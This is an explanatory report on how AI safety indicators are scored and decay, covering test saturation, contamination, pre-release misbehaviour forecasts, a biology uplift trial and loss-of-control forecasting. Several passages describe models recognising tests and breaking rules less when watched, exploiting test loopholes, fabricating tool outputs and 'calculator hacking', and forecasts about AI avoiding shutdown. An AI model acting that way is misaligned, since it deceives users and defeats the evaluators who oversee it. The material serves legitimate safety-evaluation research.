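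Safeguards on new models raise the same problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. As with OpenAI's alarm about Astra, the absence of an attack would not settle whether the danger was real. A model of similar ability that another company released without extra safeguards would provide a comparison, but no one should release a model that way for this purpose.

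### How AI indicators decay

AI indicators can lose their accuracy within a year or two, partly because the systems they measure improve quickly. A test becomes *saturated* when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a test with tasks of ten minutes to an hour would go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved in under two years.

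When a test saturates, alarms based on its scores stop tracking abilities while those abilities continue to grow. An alarm that sounds above 90 percent stays on once every new model passes that mark, while one that sounds when scores rise quickly goes silent because scores have no room left to rise. In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so an alarm set at that level has already sounded and gives no information about later models. Adding harder tasks restores a test's range but can also change old scores, as happened when METR revised GPT-5's time horizon.

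*Contamination* occurs when a test's questions or answers enter a model's training data. The model may then score well because it has seen the answers. On a test of dangerous abilities, contamination leads to false alarms, since the model appears more capable than it is. On a safety test, it leads to misses, because a model can learn to refuse the published requests without becoming safer in general.

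To detect contamination, testers can write new questions of the same difficulty and keep them private. If a model answers 85 percent of the public questions correctly but only 60 percent of the private ones, the difference suggests the public score is inflated. The comparison works whether the contamination was an accident or a developer's attempt to get a better score. But the private questions also lose their value if they leak or testers use them too often.

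Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often and exploit loopholes in tests more often, and they warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This form of decay is especially troubling because the test results can appear to show progress.

Suppose a model would break a rule in 20 percent of real situations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 5 percent of tests, the measured rate is 19 percent. If later versions recognise 30 and then 60 percent, the measured rate falls to 14 and then 8 percent, although their behaviour in real use is unchanged. An alarm set to trigger above 10 percent would sound for the first two versions but not for the third.

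To tell whether a model has become safer or just better at recognising tests, a tester needs a measure from ordinary use, such as the share of real sessions in which monitoring finds a violation. If the test results improve but that measure does not, the test has probably become a weaker indicator. If both improve, the model may be safer, provided that monitoring still catches the same share of violations.

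Finally, companies can rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. An update can improve a framework, for example by replacing a saturated test or clarifying vague wording, but it can also let a company avoid an alarm. Readers may not be able to tell which from the new text alone.

The timing and method of the change are more revealing. The Conference Board's threshold moved repeatedly, but by small amounts and in both directions, and the published alarms did not depend on it. RSM had a reasonable argument for a new unemployment alarm level of 4.5 to 5 percent, since more people were looking for work, but it proposed that level knowing that the Sahm rule had already been triggered with unemployment at 4.3 percent.

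If a company changes a threshold after publishing it, a tester can keep scoring the old threshold alongside the new one. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards when a model solves 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Its next model solves 48 percent, the company raises the threshold to 65 percent, and the following model solves 60 percent. The old rule gives an alarm, and the new one does not. If a serious attack using that model follows within the horizon, the old rule gets a hit and the new one a miss. If none follows, the old rule gets a false alarm, unless the company added the safeguards anyway. In that case, nobody can be sure the alarm was false, because the safeguards may have prevented an attack.

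## AI safety measurements checked against later outcomes

Researchers have rarely compared AI measurements with later outcomes. The most detailed comparison is a July 2026 study in which OpenAI staff forecast how often new models would misbehave and then checked those forecasts. In biology, a laboratory trial tested whether AI systems that outscored experts on written questions could help beginners do real experiments. In 2025, AI researchers named milestones that would signal automated AI research, and AI has since reached some of them.

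### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts test how a model handles hard cases, but they don't measure how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that rate directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

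Researchers took ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The share of bad replies in each category was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, GPT-5 also checked real conversations with it.

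The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These were not made entirely before the release, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

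When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 84 percent of cases. In the 13 of these cases where challenging prompts also existed, the simulation was right in 12 (92 percent) and the prompts were right in seven (54 percent). Three of the prompts' six failures were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not show a change.

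Nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much, so a fairer test of an alarm includes the cases where little happened. The study lists 27 comparable cases, covering nine categories for each of three releases. In the table, the target event is a rise in the real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the alarm is any rise in the test result.

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
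|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | 7 of 8 | 4 of 19 | 7 of 11 |
| Challenging prompts | 5 of 8 | 9 of 19 | 5 of 14 |

An alarm from the simulation has a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with only about 1.3 for an alarm from the challenging prompts. The simulation was correct in 22 of the 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 15. Never raising an alarm would have been correct in 19.

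These 27 cases provide less evidence than 27 independent cases would, because categories tend to move together within a release. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories, and the prompts predicted a fall in eight and a tie in the ninth. Two of the three releases were also studied retrospectively.

### The forecast that nothing would change

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. They used a *proper scoring rule*, which grades probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

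That average depended heavily on one category, fabricated facts. The simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 322, and the previous model's rate had been 268. Without this category, the simulation would have had the better average. It was very accurate on lying about tools, where it predicted 198, the real rate was 207, and the previous model's rate had been 65.

A typing error also affected the comparison. The registered plan listed the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The simulation therefore appeared to have a small advantage, though not a statistically significant one, and correcting the figure reversed that advantage.

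The simulation did better against rates estimated from challenging prompts, coming closer to the actual outcomes in six of nine categories. But the researchers corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say the final result should not count as confirmation. The original forecasts from March did not clearly beat either alternative.

The study reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates across all three releases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

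For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This favours the simulation as a warning indicator, because an indicator is most useful when something changes. But a safety team reading the forecasts beforehand cannot tell which categories will change by that much.

### Errors in the dangerous direction

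The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted a large fall from the previous model's rate of 11, but the rate more than tripled, so an alarm set to go off at a predicted rate of 20 would have missed the increase.

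The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This can be checked on the next release.

All five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low. Forecasts that are too low lead a safety team to miss rises. If the team had raised an alarm whenever the predicted rate was at least 1.5 times the previous model's actual rate, it would have caught one of the seven rises of that size, with no false alarms in the other 13 categories.

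This hit rate is much worse than the one in the table above, mainly because the alarm there compared one simulation with another, which cancels out any error that affects both equally. The simulation may therefore be more useful for detecting a change than for deciding whether a rate is below a safety limit.

### Harms outside the study

This study forecasts bad replies rather than the harm they cause, so a reply that helps someone plan an attack counts the same as one that offers nothing beyond a web search. The same checker also produced the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in both, the forecast will still look accurate.

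The main analysis left out business customers, outside software that runs on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. It also looked at one reply at a time. In a separate experiment on OpenAI staff's use of Codex, a simulated environment could be hard to tell from the real one, but the main study's forecasts do not cover agents that work for hours.

Simulations will mostly miss rare disasters, as Kaur's sample-size results would suggest. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may not reveal the dangers of abilities that only the new model has.

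The method reduces one problem that weakens other safety tests, which is that models can recognize them as tests. When asked to judge whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Searching simulated replies may also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. An automated search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is one success, and the researchers identified it in retrospect.

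An outside auditor could roughly check a company's forecasts with a weaker version of the method that uses public data. With WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the method correctly predicted 64 percent of the time which of two models would do better. Its average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent data.

### Expert-level biology scores and beginners in the laboratory

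In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Companies had used biology tests to help rule out danger while models scored below experts, but most of these tests could no longer do that. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models as a precaution.

The test score, treated as an indicator, had crossed its threshold. One possible target event is that AI enables untrained people to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI had this effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

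The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but no AI. In the other, 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

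The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted how many people would succeed.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, actual | 55.3% | 68.8% |

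AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. It may have helped people grow cells, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### False alarm or inconclusive trial?

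People who regard the 2025 concern as a false alarm can point out that the trial tested the claim directly and the predicted benefit did not appear. If the true success rate with AI were 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI also thought AI was less helpful at the end of the trial than near the start.

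Safeguards cannot explain the result either, because the models in the trial had their safety filters switched off. This avoids the usual difficulty of telling whether a warning was false or the precautions taken in response prevented the harm.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. So few attempts succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant effect 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds, compared with at least 95 percent if AI made no difference. The ratio of these likelihoods is about 0.67, so someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still give doubled odds a probability of 40 percent. The same calculation for tripled odds, which the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting, gives a probability of about 22 percent.

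The trial may also have come too early. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In the AI group, only 29 people made their last attempt at the assembly task with the right DNA pieces and a workable method, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original data had suggested that 56 people chose the right pieces, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle because so few of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

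The bad advice often came from the AI models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This weakens the case that warnings about current models are false alarms. But this explanation came after the trial, and another trial would be needed to test whether beginners succeed with better advice.

The trial may also have tested the wrong people. Someone with laboratory training might ask better questions and notice bad answers, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. METR, one of whose staff helped run the trial, cautions that it covered only one way AI could contribute to a biological attack, and that separate trials would be needed to test how much AI helps teams of experts.

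By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Participants used several of the models used in the laboratory trial, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

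The high test scores therefore correctly predicted that AI would help novices answer difficult biology questions, but not that it would greatly increase their success in a laboratory. This pattern seems to extend beyond novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. These tasks may be closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but the test still needs to be checked against what people achieve in the laboratory.

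The laboratory trial rules out the large benefit that forecasters expected from mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about a smaller benefit or about the models of late 2026. No later laboratory trial of similar size appears to have been published. METR has proposed running one about every six months, because four new frontier models came out during this one. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark.

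A future trial would also need to be linked to actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat trial found that AI made success five times as likely. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but making it before the trial stops people from deciding what the result means after they have seen it.

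### Milestones on the way to automated research

For automated AI research, there is no trial to report, only signs that researchers said they would watch for. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewers asked which milestones would show that AI progress was about to accelerate rapidly, or what evidence would change the researchers' minds.

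| Milestone named in 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Results near the top in mathematics and coding competitions | Already reached when the interviews took place |
| Tasks that take a person 40 hours | Expected around spring 2027 at the pace one researcher assumed; AI already completes many tasks that take a day or more |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Reached where a computer can check every line, as in formal proofs; open to dispute for ordinary software |
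| A new training method that AI proposes and verifies on a large model | One researcher expected advances of this kind within one or two years, so by September 2027 |
| AI trains a model of seven billion parameters with very little human help | Depends on how much help counts as "very little" |
| Companies keep very advanced models for internal use | Depends on how long they must hold a model back |

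The 40-hour milestone is the easiest to score because it has a number and a date, and an outside organisation, METR, does the measuring. The date comes from the researcher who proposed the milestone, who assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and thought that another five doublings might be needed.

Reaching a milestone counts as an alarm, and the alarm is correct only if the target event follows within the horizon. Here the event is something like AI research that speeds itself up without human help, but neither the event nor the horizon has an agreed definition. A correct prediction that AI will complete 40-hour tasks by spring 2027 would be a good forecast of task length, but it would not show whether such tasks lead to runaway progress.

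Some milestones are part of the event they are supposed to predict. For example, if AI trains new models on its own, the automation of AI research is already well under way. Like the Sahm rule, such a milestone would leave little time to prepare.

The competition results are weak evidence of rapid automation, with a likelihood ratio close to one, if people who doubted it also expected AI to do well in contests with clear answers. Several researchers thought that choosing good research ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. One of them suggested judging ideas in an unfamiliar field as a milestone, and progress on that would probably be better evidence.

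One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. A milestone such as "ten thousand correct lines" is easy to count but might be followed by years of ordinary progress. "AI improves itself" describes the danger, but it could already apply to any use of AI in programming. A tester can accept a concrete milestone that captures the danger imperfectly, as long as the test measures how often the danger follows.

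### Choosing the forecast to beat

Diebold and Rudebusch tested the leading index in the same way as OpenAI's simulation was tested. They asked whether the index improved on a forecast from past production alone, and with the figures available when each forecast was made, it often did not. Forecasters of the laboratory trial would also have been more accurate with a simple rule. If they had assumed that AI would make no difference and used their 12 percent estimate for the internet group for the AI group too, their error for the AI group would have been about 7 percentage points instead of 22.

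A forecast of "no change" is a hard baseline to beat when the quantity usually stays about the same, as many misbehaviour rates did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. AI abilities improve almost every month, which makes that baseline far too easy to beat, so an indicator of a coming leap in ability has to predict better than a line drawn through recent progress.

If beginners do better with 2026 models than with 2025 models, the rise in the models' biology test scores will seem to have predicted the improvement, but so will the models' release dates. The scores add information only if, among models released at about the same time, those with higher scores help beginners more.

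## Scoring an indicator before its event has ever happened

Nobody can check a warning indicator against a lasting loss of control over AI, because none has happened. A tester can still score forecasts of the indicator and check whether the indicator predicts milder events that do occur. Researchers have also asked experts how much a particular indicator would change their estimate of the probability of a lasting loss of control. The answers show which indicators experts would find convincing, but not whether the experts are right.

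### Grading a forecast

Forecasters mostly use two proper scoring rules. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

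Suppose three people forecast whether a company's next model will cross the alarm threshold on a hacking test.

| Forecast | Brier, if it crosses | Brier, if it does not | Logarithmic, if it crosses | Logarithmic, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80 percent and says so expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 99 percent would worsen the expected score to about 0.20, and saying 50 percent would worsen it to 0.25.

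The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Raising a wrong forecast from 80 to 99 percent makes the penalty about one and a half times as large under the Brier score, but almost three times as large under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who says 100 percent and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The logarithmic score's severity suits warning indicators, because their most dangerous error is to be certain that nothing will happen.

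Neither rule helps much with forecasts of the grave event itself. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 0.1 percent chance each year and another gives it 1 percent. After ten years without the event, their logarithmic scores are −0.01 and −0.10. Ten such years are only 1.09 times as likely under the lower forecast, so the scores hardly show which forecaster is better. Forecasts of the indicator's next value can separate good forecasters from bad ones much sooner.

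### What a forecaster expects to learn

*Value of information* is the expected size of the change in a person's belief about an event when they learn an indicator's result. Increases and decreases must both add to the total, because otherwise they should cancel out on average. A person who expected the result to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it.

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance. They think a certain warning sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, their estimate will rise to 30 percent, and if it doesn't, their estimate will fall to 5 percent. The usual way to measure the change uses the uncertainty in a probability *x*:

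*H*(*x*) = −*x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)

The uncertainty is 0.325 now. Once the person knows whether the sign appeared, it will be 0.2 × *H*(0.30) + 0.8 × *H*(0.05), or 0.281, on average. The difference, 0.044, is the value of information, which is also how much the person expects their logarithmic score to improve. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth the full 0.325, so this sign is worth about 14 percent of the maximum.

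The Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to look for warning signs of human extinction caused by AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would greatly change that estimate. The result was a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event makes the next more or less likely.

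The 24 interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on them, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. A separate group of 11 experts each rated part of the shortlist.

| Question | Chance of "yes" (superforecasters) | Share of maximum value (superforecasters) | Share of maximum value (experts) |
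|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little | 6% | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, a developer disables a costly AI system after it seeks power | 38% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, a leading company's AI is found to have deceived people | 32% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
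| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2030, AI passes a demanding Turing test (popular site question) | 43% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular questions due by then (*p* = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that some gain was to be expected, since people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right.

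The ninefold figure also depends heavily on one superforecaster, who gave the 2030 question about AI shutting people out only a 0.5 percent chance of a "yes" but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Those answers give the question 25 percent of the maximum value. Without them, the question's average would drop from 3.6 to about 0.5 percent, and the ninefold gain would be closer to sixfold.

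The ratings were also unstable. Two months earlier, the same superforecasters had spent about a minute rating each of the 2030 questions, and the correlation between those ratings and their later ones was 0.03. They had all rated a question about AI revenue as worthless, but it ranked second in the longer survey. More careful thought may explain some of the change, but a ranking that can shift this much is a poor basis for choosing which indicators to watch.

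The top question also shows that a sign can have a high value of information and still be useless as a warning, because the measure doesn't account for lead time. An AI disaster with over a million deaths would provide a great deal of information about the risk of extinction, but only after a catastrophe had happened.

### Two camps and one question

Before the longer survey, the institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to find questions that might settle the matter. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes this "adversarial collaboration", which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 0.10 percent. At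 the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 percent.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of participants disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent.

Both camps could have similar expectations for 2030 and still disagree about 2100. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the median forecasts were much closer, at 30 and 40 percent.

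Even whether an event would raise or lower a forecaster's estimate can be unclear. Some worried participants said that a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents would lower their estimate of catastrophe, because governments would finally respond. In the conditional-trees study, experts said that AI shutting people out of money or voting would raise their estimate. A tester who asks for a conditional forecast therefore needs to say what response the forecaster should assume.

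### Belief is not accuracy

The value-of-information scores came entirely from forecasters' own probabilities. Someone who firmly believed that comets cause floods would correctly calculate a high value of information for the sighting of a comet. A tester has to wait for outcomes to measure an indicator's accuracy.

Both studies collected beliefs mostly in 2023. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the indicator questions to the public. As of December 2026, neither Metaculus nor the institute appears to have published an official answer to any question from the two studies, and most of the near-term questions run until 2030.

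The question about deception may already have an answer. It resolves as "yes" if, among other possibilities, a top AI company publicly reports that one of its leading models behaved deceptively. OpenAI's July 2026 figures on how often GPT-5.4 lied about its tools seem to meet a literal reading of that condition. On average, the superforecasters gave "yes" a 32 percent chance and the experts gave it 66 percent. If the question resolves as "yes", those averages would earn Brier scores of 0.46 and 0.12. Lower is better, so the experts would have done clearly better on this one question.

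The superforecasters' answers implied that a "yes" would roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk, while the experts' answers implied a rise of about a tenth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again as questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. This would be a useful test of consistency, although a consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

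The institute has better evidence on accuracy from an earlier tournament with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so neither group's record is a reason to prefer its list of warning signs. Accuracy over three years also doesn't show that either group will be accurate over 75. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years.

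### A procedure for scoring an untested indicator

Expert beliefs can help to choose an indicator. After that, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Register the target event, the horizon and the threshold in public, and name the person or group that will rule on the event.
2. Freeze the data source. Specify the version of the test and what happens if its owner changes it or stops publishing.
3. State the expected false-alarm rate and how you arrived at it.
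4. Name a baseline, meaning the forecast that someone could make without the indicator.
5. Choose milder events that will be settled within a year or two, and publish a probability for each one with and without the indicator.
6. Discount for selection. List the other indicators and thresholds you looked at, and move the likelihood ratio towards one.
7. Set a review date and a rule for retiring the indicator.

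The procedure requires the indicator's supporters to commit to claims that could turn out false, and it scores those claims within a couple of years.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that some people read as a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. The model's *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average logarithmic score of its predictions with the sign reversed, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

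*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss has one big advantage over most AI measurements because models still have room to improve on it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

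In the table, the faster fall counts as a warning of AI-driven research acceleration. All the table's numbers are illustrative except the old rate of 0.022.

| Part | Registered version |
|---|---|
| Target event | Over six months, AI makes research at OpenAI at least five times as fast as its staff could have managed without it |
| Horizon | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Threshold | At the end of 2026, the lowest loss of any released OpenAI model is at least 0.066 below the lowest a year earlier (three times the old rate) |
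| Data source | OpenAI's current sample of code; if OpenAI replaces it, the test is void unless the company scores the old models on the new sample |
| Who rules | An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's records, by 31 March 2028 |
| Baseline | A 20 percent chance of the event, whatever happens to the loss |

The event is the hardest part to define. A factor of two would be too low a threshold, because AI may already have doubled the output of individual researchers. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents plausibly more than double the output of researchers at Anthropic.

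Outsiders would also struggle to check the ruling. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. An evaluator at OpenAI might well be unable to tell whether the factor was three or six. The registration should therefore allow a ruling of "unclear" and specify how to score it, for example by leaving the event out and relying on the milder events.

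#### How often would the alarm be false?

The indicator would have given a false alarm on OpenAI's past models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023. That fall of 0.08 exceeds the threshold, so the alarm would have been on at the end of 2023, though few people would argue that AI was driving research then.

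The indicator gave at least one false alarm in the three years from 2023 to 2025, so the best available estimate of its false-alarm rate is about 33 percent. That estimate is very uncertain because it uses only three years of data. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a true rate of 86 percent would still be consistent with one false alarm in three years. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would remove the 2023 alarm, but a tester who did so after seeing that alarm would be fitting the rule to past data.

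The straight line that Cotra and Denain fitted to the years before 2026 averages over this jump. Their comparison of the two rates describes the data fairly, but the sevenfold difference can give the impression that nothing similar had happened before.

Other measures have also sped up for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and again attributed it to reasoning models. The paper compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. This is a sound precaution, and a tester could do the same for loss.

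#### What would the alarm miss?

AI could speed up research without affecting pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

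The gains from training after pretraining can be large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that reasoning models with downloadable weights improve about half as fast when their loss stays the same as the best such models improve overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. The same may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

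An illustrative hit rate of 60 percent allows for these misses. Dividing it by a false-alarm rate of 33 percent gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which would raise the 20 percent baseline to 31 percent.

#### How much to discount

Cotra and Denain let the data determine when loss began to fall faster, and people began treating loss as a sign of research acceleration after seeing it fall faster. Both are reasons to give this evidence less weight. But OpenAI did not choose the measure to fit the events of 2026. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an earlier discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes them as saying that the internal codebase was still their best test and joking that a model *is* its loss on that code.

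No standard formula covers a case like this. One simple method is to take the square root of the likelihood ratio, which halves the weight of the evidence on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of 1.8 becomes 1.34, and the alarm raises the probability from 20 to 25 percent. If the event happens in 2027, the 25 percent forecast will earn a logarithmic score 0.22 better than the baseline's. If it doesn't, the score will be 0.06 worse.

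One such result would settle very little. It would also take over a year to arrive.

#### Tests that come sooner

A rival explanation leads to a different prediction about the loss. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of larger training runs then arrived together around March 2026. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", without insisting that it is true.

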